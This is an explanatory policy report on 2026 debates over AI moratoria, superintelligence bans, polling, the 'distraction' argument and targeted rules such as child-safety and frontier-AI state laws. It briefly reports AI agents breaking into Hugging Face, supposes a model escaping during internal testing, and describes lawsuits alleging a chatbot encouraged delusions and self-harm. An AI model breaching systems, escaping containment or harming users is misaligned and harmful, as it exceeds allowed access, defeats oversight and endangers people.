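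They also want investors to pause financing and disclose their exposure. The moratorium would end only when five conditions are met:

- independent assessors certify advanced models before release;
- companies disclose their safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents;
- companies must prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for failure;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement;
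- governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

This goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, because it would stop the sale of frontier models as well as the development of more powerful systems. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans". They set no threshold of capability or computing power, so the definition could cover the chatbots that hospitals and newspapers already use. The fourth condition would keep part of the ban in place after the moratorium ends.

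The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026) calls on governments to base AI rules on international human rights law. A different coalition published it on 2 October, and it does not ask for a moratorium. Most of its 80 endorsers come from what the organisers call the global majority, the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere who make up most of humanity. The letter lists harms including biased outputs, surveillance, military uses, and the exploitation of data workers, who label and clean the material that developers use for training. Many of these workers live far from the companies they serve, and a halt to training might eliminate their jobs, whereas a labour standard would improve them.

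The October endorsers prefer several overlapping initiatives to "a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator". They want narrowly tailored rules, and warn about both inappropriate government action and regulatory capture. People who have lived under governments that censor the internet have good reason to fear a powerful new regulator. The September group wants a binding international agreement. That could in principle be one of those initiatives, but a worldwide halt is hard to describe as narrowly tailored.

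The Elders, a group of former world leaders, also chose regulation. Their *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, written with others in April 2026, says that "AI is here to stay" and calls for a more inclusive global dialogue in which the United Nations has an essential role. The signatories include Kenya's technology envoy, former presidents of Colombia and Mongolia, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had both signed the Statement on Superintelligence six months earlier, so signing a call for regulation does not show that someone opposes a ban.

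### What the public supports

The Future of Life Institute has paid for two American polls on these questions, and the results depend heavily on which options respondents were given. Tavern Research ran the second with the institute, surveying 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026.

| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, U.S. adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never; 34% only after proof of safety and control; 5% without regulation |
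| 2026, likely voters | Should superintelligence be prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support? | 69% agree; 9% disagree |
| 2026, likely voters | Must powerful AI systems have a mechanism that lets people shut them down promptly? | 83% agree |
| 2026, likely voters | Strong oversight with people in charge, or fast progress with few rules? | 80% for oversight; 10% for speed |

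A permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders bill, clearly matches the wishes of only the 30% who said "never". A conditional ban also attracts people who want proof first, which brings support to 64% in the first poll and 69% in the second. This difference does not show that opinion moved, because the first poll covered all adults and offered several answers, while the second asked likely voters to agree or disagree, a format that tends to raise agreement.

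The prohibition was also the least popular of the individual principles in the institute's summary of the 2026 poll. More people supported independent review before development (77%), criminal penalties for some executives (77%) and human authority to override AI (85%). About 22% neither agreed nor disagreed with the prohibition, which suggests many voters have no firm view of it.

The 80% figure is even weaker evidence of support for a ban. The option those respondents chose included human control, privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability, and the alternative was to avoid heavy rules and let markets decide what works. Someone who wanted safety tests but no ban would choose the first option, and so would someone who wanted all AI development stopped. Light regulation is unpopular, including among Trump voters, 73% of whom chose oversight. A question that offered "prohibit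 superintelligence" and "allow it under strict regulation" as rival answers would be more informative, but neither poll's published results include one.

The 2026 poll's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 435 people. The institute weighted the answers to match the electorate, and heavy weighting makes a sample less precise. The imprecision hardly matters for a gap of 60 points, but it does matter when ranking principles that are only two or three points apart.

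### Who wrote the declaration, and who agreed to it?

About 90 people attended the New Orleans meeting that led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them. Nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in, and the guest list is still private, so outsiders cannot check which communities were missing.

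The institute deliberately invited no one from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, said that at other events corporate interests came to dominate "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". Excluding the industry was sensible, but the same reasoning applies to her own organisation. The institute has a large budget, gives grants to other groups, chose the guests and published the result, so it had much more bargaining power than a parents' charity at the same event.

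The guests did have some influence. Weingarten helped draft the text although she could not attend, and each position in it had the approval of at least 94% of those present. However, the institute had selected these people, and Nguyen reports no vote by the members of any union or church. Union presidents at least answer to members who can replace them, while the founder of an advocacy group usually does not answer to the parents or patients she speaks for. She may still know their problems far better than any official.

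The institute first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, then corrected the entry to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body that cannot commit the federation's unions. The list of endorsing organisations also includes small businesses such as a sports photography website, several names that appear twice, and one entry that reads "Self". Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that Tegmark has called the coalition's breadth striking. The prominent names support his claim, but the length of the list adds little to it.

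Javorsky accepted that a room full of activists might not be representative, but said the institute's poll showed that the principles resonate with "real people". The poll does show that voters like the principles, but not that they would have chosen the same ones, because the institute wrote them before polling voters.

Other coalitions have interests as well. The Global Network Initiative, which promotes freedom of expression and privacy in the technology industry, co-leads the project behind the October human rights letter, which recommends that AI companies adopt the initiative's own principles. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports The Elders' work on AI. Neither fact makes the demands wrong, and both organisations disclose the connection. The September signatories base their authority on having documented AI's harms for years. This claim to expertise is a good reason to listen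 to them, but it does not give them a mandate from the people harmed.

### Seats at the United Nations

The 5Rights coalition published its ten measures just before governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), contains a joint business statement to the same meeting. The statement called for wide adoption of AI and for "supportive policy conditions". Children's advocates and business groups could both submit their views, so access to the process was not the main difference between them.

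At a gathering in Geneva that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, participants concluded that international AI governance had created places to talk but had not moved "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency for affected communities". The Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) also records their complaint that nobody explains how contributions shape the outcome. They asked for clearer rules on who gets to take part, and raised the problem of money. A trade association can send staff to Geneva as part of their jobs, while a data worker in Nairobi would need someone to pay for the flight and the lost wages.

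The groups that ask for stronger oversight do not always work together. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared the October human rights letter with *Pacing the Frontier* and two letters on independent testing. All four supported independent oversight, but few people had signed more than one, and their organisers had worked separately. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative and wants more cooperation, so he has a stake in that conclusion, but the letters clearly differed in numbers of signatures. The AI companies' employees had gathered 1,386 by November, while the human rights letter had 84. The employees also had leverage that the other signatories lacked, because their employers need them to build the next model.

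## Does arguing about bans distract from present harms?

The organisations that called for a global moratorium in September 2026 included fraud, surveillance and lost jobs among their reasons. In 2023, some of the best-known researchers on these kinds of harm had rejected a much milder call for a pause. They argued that warnings about future superhuman machines draw attention away from people AI already hurts.

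### The reply to the pause letter

The letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, soon published a reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter steered discussion towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds".

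*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Its four signatories wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

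Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which depends on open models and might be hurt by limits on AI development. But she and her co-authors had published their concerns two years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so they did not invent those concerns to oppose a pause.

Others soon took up the charge. *Nature* published an editorial in June 2023 which, as *Big bang, low bar* quotes it, called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive". The charge contains four separate claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

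- talk of catastrophe or bans lowers public concern about present harms;
- it takes news coverage from them;
- it takes legislators' time and research money from them;
- it lets companies appear responsible while they avoid binding rules.

Some AI dangers that were only imagined in 2023 are now present. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and harmed the company. Nearly all the research on distraction predates the break-in, and its categories of risk fit 2023 better than they fit today.

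### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly whether such narratives reduce public concern about immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific and balanced by ideology and gender. Study 1 surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 surveyed 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

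Each participant saw five news headlines with a few lines of text, or none at all. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated statements about AI on up to three measures:

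- **capability**, or how likely AI is to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem;
- **likelihood**, or how probable the problem is within ten years;
- **impact**, or how significant it would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability question. The researchers then realised that it mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

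The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

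| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
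| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms showed more worry, though only one of the increases was clearly more than chance. Regardless of what they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and they rated the impact of the two about equally.

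The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall is small, less than 5% of the scale's range, and it did not recur in Study 3, which had a larger sample. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random. A third test of that measure would be worthwhile.

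Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the result supports. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online essay which argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

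The experiments measured what individuals thought a few minutes after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. On a rating scale, participants can also give every danger nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair who schedules a hearing on extinction has one day fewer for everything else. In the first two studies the researchers also asked people to rank risks, which does require choosing between them, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings. The headlines were about catastrophe, so the effect of arguing about a ban remains untested.

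*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

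Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to capture the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when a message is about something that affects people personally, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. If they are right, campaigners for a ban are unlikely to be drawing many supporters away from other causes, though they might still be wasting money that could have built support for regulation.

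### News coverage

Articles about extinction are a small part of the news about AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI, then used a language model to sort the effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

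| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The model put about 15% of cases in a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked its choices against 1,060 made by people. They therefore kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Even if it missed 30% of the existential-risk cases, their true share would be about 10%, far below the share for societal risks. The collection also leaves out paywalled articles, and therefore many of the newspapers that politicians read.

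The same team's six-country analysis gives a higher upper limit for catastrophe's share of American coverage. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that 20% of American articles about AI's negative effects mentioned system safety, failures and limitations, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harm and 31% for misuse. The safety category includes both loss of control and ordinary malfunctions, so catastrophe can account for only part of the 20%. In this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and left-leaning ones about weak safeguards. The articles come from the same news database and period as the larger collection, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

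These figures rule out the idea that doomsday stories have taken over the news. They don't show whether such stories displaced others, because an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when journalists wrote about little else. Finding out requires comparing coverage before and after the doomsday stories appeared.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied which AI risks were discussed in opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers. They read 318 pieces that mentioned AI, kept the 74 that were really about it, and judged whether each argued mainly about a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential one, or neither. After January 2023, the number about near-term risks rose more than the number about long-term ones. If the pause letter had displaced discussion of present harms, one would expect the opposite. But the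 sample is small and ends in October 2023, and ChatGPT had just made editors want more articles of every kind about AI, so near-term risks might have gained even more without the letter.

The Swedish evidence partly supports another of the critics' worries, that a narrow group leads the debate. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, companies 15 and politicians 14. Scientists who warn of extinction therefore have better access to opinion pages than most people who lose a job or a benefit because of an algorithm.

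News about the AI industry may take more coverage away from present harms than arguments about bans do. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of the British media, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up a third of the sources, almost twice the share of academics. Those figures are old, but AI companies are no less newsworthy now. A reporter who covers each new model has less time to investigate how a benefits office uses AI, whether or not anyone is warning about extinction.

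### Legislators' time and research money

Defenders of the ban campaign often point out that activity on both present harms and future risks has grown. Whether this answers the charge of distraction depends on whether the extra time spent on future risks would otherwise have gone to present harms.

If interest in AI is growing anyway, debate about AI catastrophe can distract from AI's present harms even while both get more attention. Suppose a committee spends four days of hearings on present harms one year. The next year it spends six days on present harms and four on catastrophe, taking the extra six days from other subjects. Present harms got more time than before, but the committee might have given them all ten days if it had not been discussing catastrophe. If it had instead set aside only six days for AI, four days on catastrophe would have left two for present harms, down from four,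 and the distraction would be obvious.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms and judged the claim largely unsupported. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. One would expect the reverse if fear of catastrophe were crowding out everything else.

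These are selected examples, and supporters of the charge could choose others. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. That is fair for one meeting, but a summit also influences what officials work on afterwards. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the laws the paper cites.

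Enacted laws are a better measure than bill counts of whether arguing about bans distracts Congress from present harms, because introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort. A count would record Senator Sanders's superintelligence ban and his data centre moratorium as one bill on each subject, regardless of how much committee time either received. By December 2026 Congress had passed no laws on superintelligence, so it has given that subject little of its limited time.

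ControlAI is the clearest case of a campaign that competes for lawmakers' attention, because it discourages its staff from raising other problems with AI. A member of parliament who meets ControlAI for half an hour will hear about little besides extinction. But the same member can also meet a trade union, and nobody has shown that those who endorsed ControlAI's statement did less about other AI problems afterwards. The Future of Life Institute took the opposite approach in its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which covers both extinction and present harms.

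The pause letter did not cause an obvious drop in charitable funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which is about two-thirds more per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work of this kind, though it may not all have been paid, and these figures don't cover the years since. But the biggest donors to the ban campaign, such as Jaan Tallinn, became interested in AI because they feared extinction, and they probably would not have funded research on biased hiring software instead. Public research agencies are more likely to face a trade-off, because they divide a fixed budget.

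Research on AI safety has grown quickly but doesn't cover everything people worry about. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Papers on safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from 9% to 12% of all papers. Their main topics were present harms: discrimination, hate speech, misinformation and factual errors. Yet only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on thinking and mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

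Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for this gap. Companies study what the law already covers and what makes customers trust a product. Researchers prefer problems that are easy to identify and likely to produce quick results, and industry's money and computers draw universities towards industry's interests. Fear of extinction is not among them. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that these explanations rest largely on their own judgement. They also left work on loss of control out of their comparison, so their figures cannot show whether it reduced the number of papers on other subjects. Their explanations do suggest that researchers can neglect a serious present harm for ordinary commercial and academic reasons.

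### Voluntary safety instead of law

The claim about companies has better support, but it is more about the industry's use of safety language than about calls for a ban. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes how a technology that protects people can also protect a company from regulation. The paper takes its framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it.

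A company avoids a law by arranging its activity so that the law arguably doesn't apply. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said neither company could see the other's identifiable data. Google could therefore learn which advertisements worked while arguing that the privacy rules for personal information did not cover the exchange.

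A company changes the law by persuading legislators to write it differently, and Yew and Judge think three safety practices can help with this:

- **Open release.** In 2021 Google asked the European Union to place open-source software outside the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. An alliance that includes Meta and IBM later asked for similar exceptions in SB 1047.
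- **Evaluations.** Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. They describe the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises, but the science behind them as too "nascent" for detailed laws. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
- **Automated alignment.** Some companies use AI to supervise the training of other AI. A European Parliament document said that Anthropic's version of this method "ensures" that a model follows its rules. Such wording can make human oversight seem unnecessary and obscure who is liable when something goes wrong.

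Yew and Judge do not argue that these practices fail to protect anyone. A good test can still serve as an excuse for having no law. Amodei's point is partly right, because a statute that fixed the details of testing in 2024 would be out of date by now. But that supports letting a regulator update the tests, not leaving them voluntary, and by November 2026 Amodei himself was proposing legislation that required them.

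Their evidence is mostly what companies asked for and how those companies described their products. Only the AI Act example includes a change in the law, and Google's request may not have caused it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence establishes motive and opportunity for regulatory capture, but not that capture occurred.

SB 1047 is a sharper test because companies had to respond to an actual bill. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts such agreements with the fierce campaign that large parts of the industry, with Anthropic a partial exception, fought against SB 1047. According to the paper, the bill would have required documentation and review for only a very narrow class of advanced models. The contrast is good evidence that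 many companies prefer voluntary commitments to legal duties. Anthropic had even assured customers in 2023 that its safety policy "will not alter current uses of Claude".

But SB 1047 was a bill about catastrophic risk. If companies talked about catastrophe mainly to protect themselves from rules on bias or privacy, they should have welcomed a narrow bill that left those subjects alone, but most of them fought it. They seem to have resisted binding rules on any subject, which fits Yew and Judge's account better than the original charge.

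Swoboda and colleagues add that warning of catastrophe would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it makes the public and politicians more likely to demand it. They also note that companies talk about present harms when their reputation is at stake. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and the company withdrew the feature for further testing. But warning of catastrophe is less risky for a company that expects the government to settle for promises. The closest example is the voluntary accord that followed the warnings about superintelligence in the summer of 2026.

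This still does not make the campaign for a ban responsible. A law that sends violators to prison is very different from a voluntary promise, and campaigners criticise companies for the same gap that Yew and Judge describe between what companies say and what they are obliged to do. The campaigners' warnings may help the companies anyway by making any agreement about superintelligence look like an achievement.

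### Does demanding a ban help or hurt milder rules?

An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable, but it can also discredit everyone who seems to be on the same side. Social movement researchers call both radical flank effects.

Some events of 2026 seem to show calls for a ban helping milder proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act, with its voluntary guidelines, appeared on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, and Casar later proposed a narrower bill. But the Hugging Face breach could explain both bills on its own, because it gave every legislator a reason to act. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll found more support for independent review of AI systems than for a prohibition. That suggests there is room for a compromise, but not that calls for a ban created it.

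Researchers could test quite cheaply whether calls for a ban increase support for milder rules, using an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. They would tell half of the participants about a proposal to ban superintelligence, then ask everyone about the same licensing law. If support for licensing were higher in the half told about the ban, the proposal would be helping the milder rule, at least with the public.

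The evidence for a backlash is no stronger. Leading the Future began before the Statement on Superintelligence and both of Sanders's bills. The trade group leader Adam Kovacevich blamed its creation on Anthropic's support for state laws, which were far milder than a ban. The 2023 pause letter came earlier and may have contributed to the industry's hostility, but it led to no legislation that companies needed to defeat.

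Fear of foreign competition may also explain the turn against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety oversight will make their countries secure by helping them dominate AI. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it is mistaken. A government that holds this belief would want to loosen rules on AI even if nobody had proposed a ban. Trump's speech at the United Nations fits this explanation, though his earlier remark that fears about AI are a "hoax" fits the backlash explanation better.

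The two explanations may be connected. *Nature*'s editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race, presumably because each would want a potentially world-ending technology before its rivals had it. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk increased hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. That is convincing for investors, who want products that sell, but less so for defence ministries, which pay more attention to warnings about AI's power and whose reaction is harder to measure.

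### Who gains from a focus on concrete harms?

Companies can also use the distraction charge for their own ends. When Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, he said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was developing ever larger models and publishing their weights, so a limit on development would have seriously hurt its business. Clegg may have been sincere and right, but his position also suited Meta, which preferred regulators to look at what people do with AI rather than at how powerful its next model would be.

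A demand for concrete evidence can delay regulation in much the same way. Yew and Judge cite research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who compare some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. Waiting for proof is sensible if a harm is small and reversible, such as bad restaurant advice from a chatbot, but not if a danger might occur only once, because the proof would come too late.

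Rules that apply only to the use of AI can also require too little of developers. In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, weak standards reduced safety when they applied only to the company that adapts a general AI model, not to its creator. A hospital, for instance, might have to check a diagnostic system built on a general model whose training data it has never seen, while the developer, which knows much more about the model, would have no legal duty to make it safer. The result concerns weak standards, so it is not evidence against strict rules on use.

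None of this undermines the 2023 reply, which called for accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Those demands would impose duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their models. One way to tell such a position from one that is merely convenient is to ask whether a speaker who puts present harms first also supports binding rules against them. Leading the Future fails this test as long as it campaigns to override state AI laws without equally strong national ones, because some of the state laws deal with deepfakes and other present harms. The same test applies to campaigners for a ban. The Future of Life Institute has endorsed a long list of such rules, while ControlAI has chosen to work only on extinction risk.

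## Which rules would address which harms?

Governments can regulate an AI model while its developer trains it, while the developer's own staff use it, when the developer releases it, or when customers use it. They can also make a company pay after harm has occurred. A rule can prevent only harms that happen after the point where it applies, so its usefulness depends on when the harm would happen.

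The table compares four kinds of rule in four cases. The ban permanently prohibits superintelligence but not the precursor traits in the Sanders bill. The pause halts the training of models more powerful than today's. A release rule requires tests or approval before a developer releases a model.

| Case | Superintelligence ban | Pause | Release rule | Targeted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a child | Leaves today's chatbots on sale | Leaves today's chatbots on sale | Helps if the tests cover children | Sets child-safety duties, but companies must know who is a child |
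| A data centre raises electricity bills | Has little effect | May slow new demand, but existing centres keep running | Has no effect | Makes the centre pay for its connection, but regional power prices may still rise |
| An open-weight model could help make a biological weapon | Misses a model that is not superintelligent | Prevents stronger models, but not the release of one that exists | Can stop publication, but cannot recall copies | Screens orders for synthetic DNA, but misses other suppliers |
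| A model escapes during internal testing | Misses a model that is not superintelligent | Prevents stronger models, but existing ones can still escape | Comes too late | Requires containment and reporting, but containment can fail |

### A chatbot that harms a child

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

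The states are enforcing existing law, which bars companies from misleading customers about the safety of any product, including chatbots, so they do not have to wait for Congress. But they have to prove their claims, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. A deception claim also depends on what the company told people. If a company had warned that its chatbot was unsuitable for children, the states would find it harder to prove deception, even if many children used it.

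A statute can impose duties in advance. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, then at least every three hours the chatbot must remind the child to take a break and say that it is not human. A company may dispute whether its general-purpose assistant is a "companion", and it may not know a user's age. A bill in Congress, the SAFE KIDS Act, would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control for chatbots, according to the Office of Sen. John Curtis (*Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*).

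Laws on frontier AI would probably not cover this case. The state laws described below define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot could harm thousands of children in separate conversations without meeting that definition.

### Bans on particular practices

The European Union's AI Act contains several bans, none of which prohibits developing a powerful model. In the form the EU adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibits these practices among others:

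- manipulating people in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty in such ways;
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

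These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU lawmakers have since worked on amendments, including a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

The second ban on the list could cover a chatbot that makes lonely teenagers dependent on it. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited their age, distorted their behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. That is difficult, but the regulator would not have to decide how intelligent the model was.

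The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in 2025, asks governments to agree on similar prohibitions worldwide by the end of 2026. Its examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The signatories include PauseAI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's security chief and the Chinese developer Zhipu (as Z.ai). Few proposals in this debate have drawn support from such different interests. However, the campaign does not endorse any particular red line, so the signatories may disagree about where to draw one.

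### A data centre that raises electricity bills

State regulators can set electricity rates so that households don't pay for grid upgrades built for data centres. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and substations for a data centre and recovers a third of the cost from its 500,000 households. Each household would eventually pay $200. The regulator could instead charge the data centre the full cost and require a minimum payment, so that other customers would not cover the bill if the centre used less power than it had reserved.

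In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to make new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for unused equipment. It does not stop large data centres from raising the price of electricity, which may affect neighbouring states that had no say in the projects.

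A ban on superintelligence would do little for these households, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models. Sanders's data centre moratorium would stop new demand, but it would also block developers willing to pay the full cost and would not lower bills that have already gone up.

### The state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, the only one in force by early December 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks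 from their internal use of models. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general enforces it, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains. Fines reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

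None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason to keep test procedures out of statutes. But a company that writes its own framework can decide how much risk to accept, and the public may be able to do no more than find out that the company has accepted too much.

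### Who pays under a $500 million threshold?

Most of the cost of complying with the state laws falls on the incumbents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use revenue only to define "large" developers, so a smaller company that trains a big enough model still has the lighter duties. A start-up that slightly adapts someone else's model has none of these duties. This weakens the charge that the laws crush start-ups, although the burden is still heaviest for a challenger just above the threshold.

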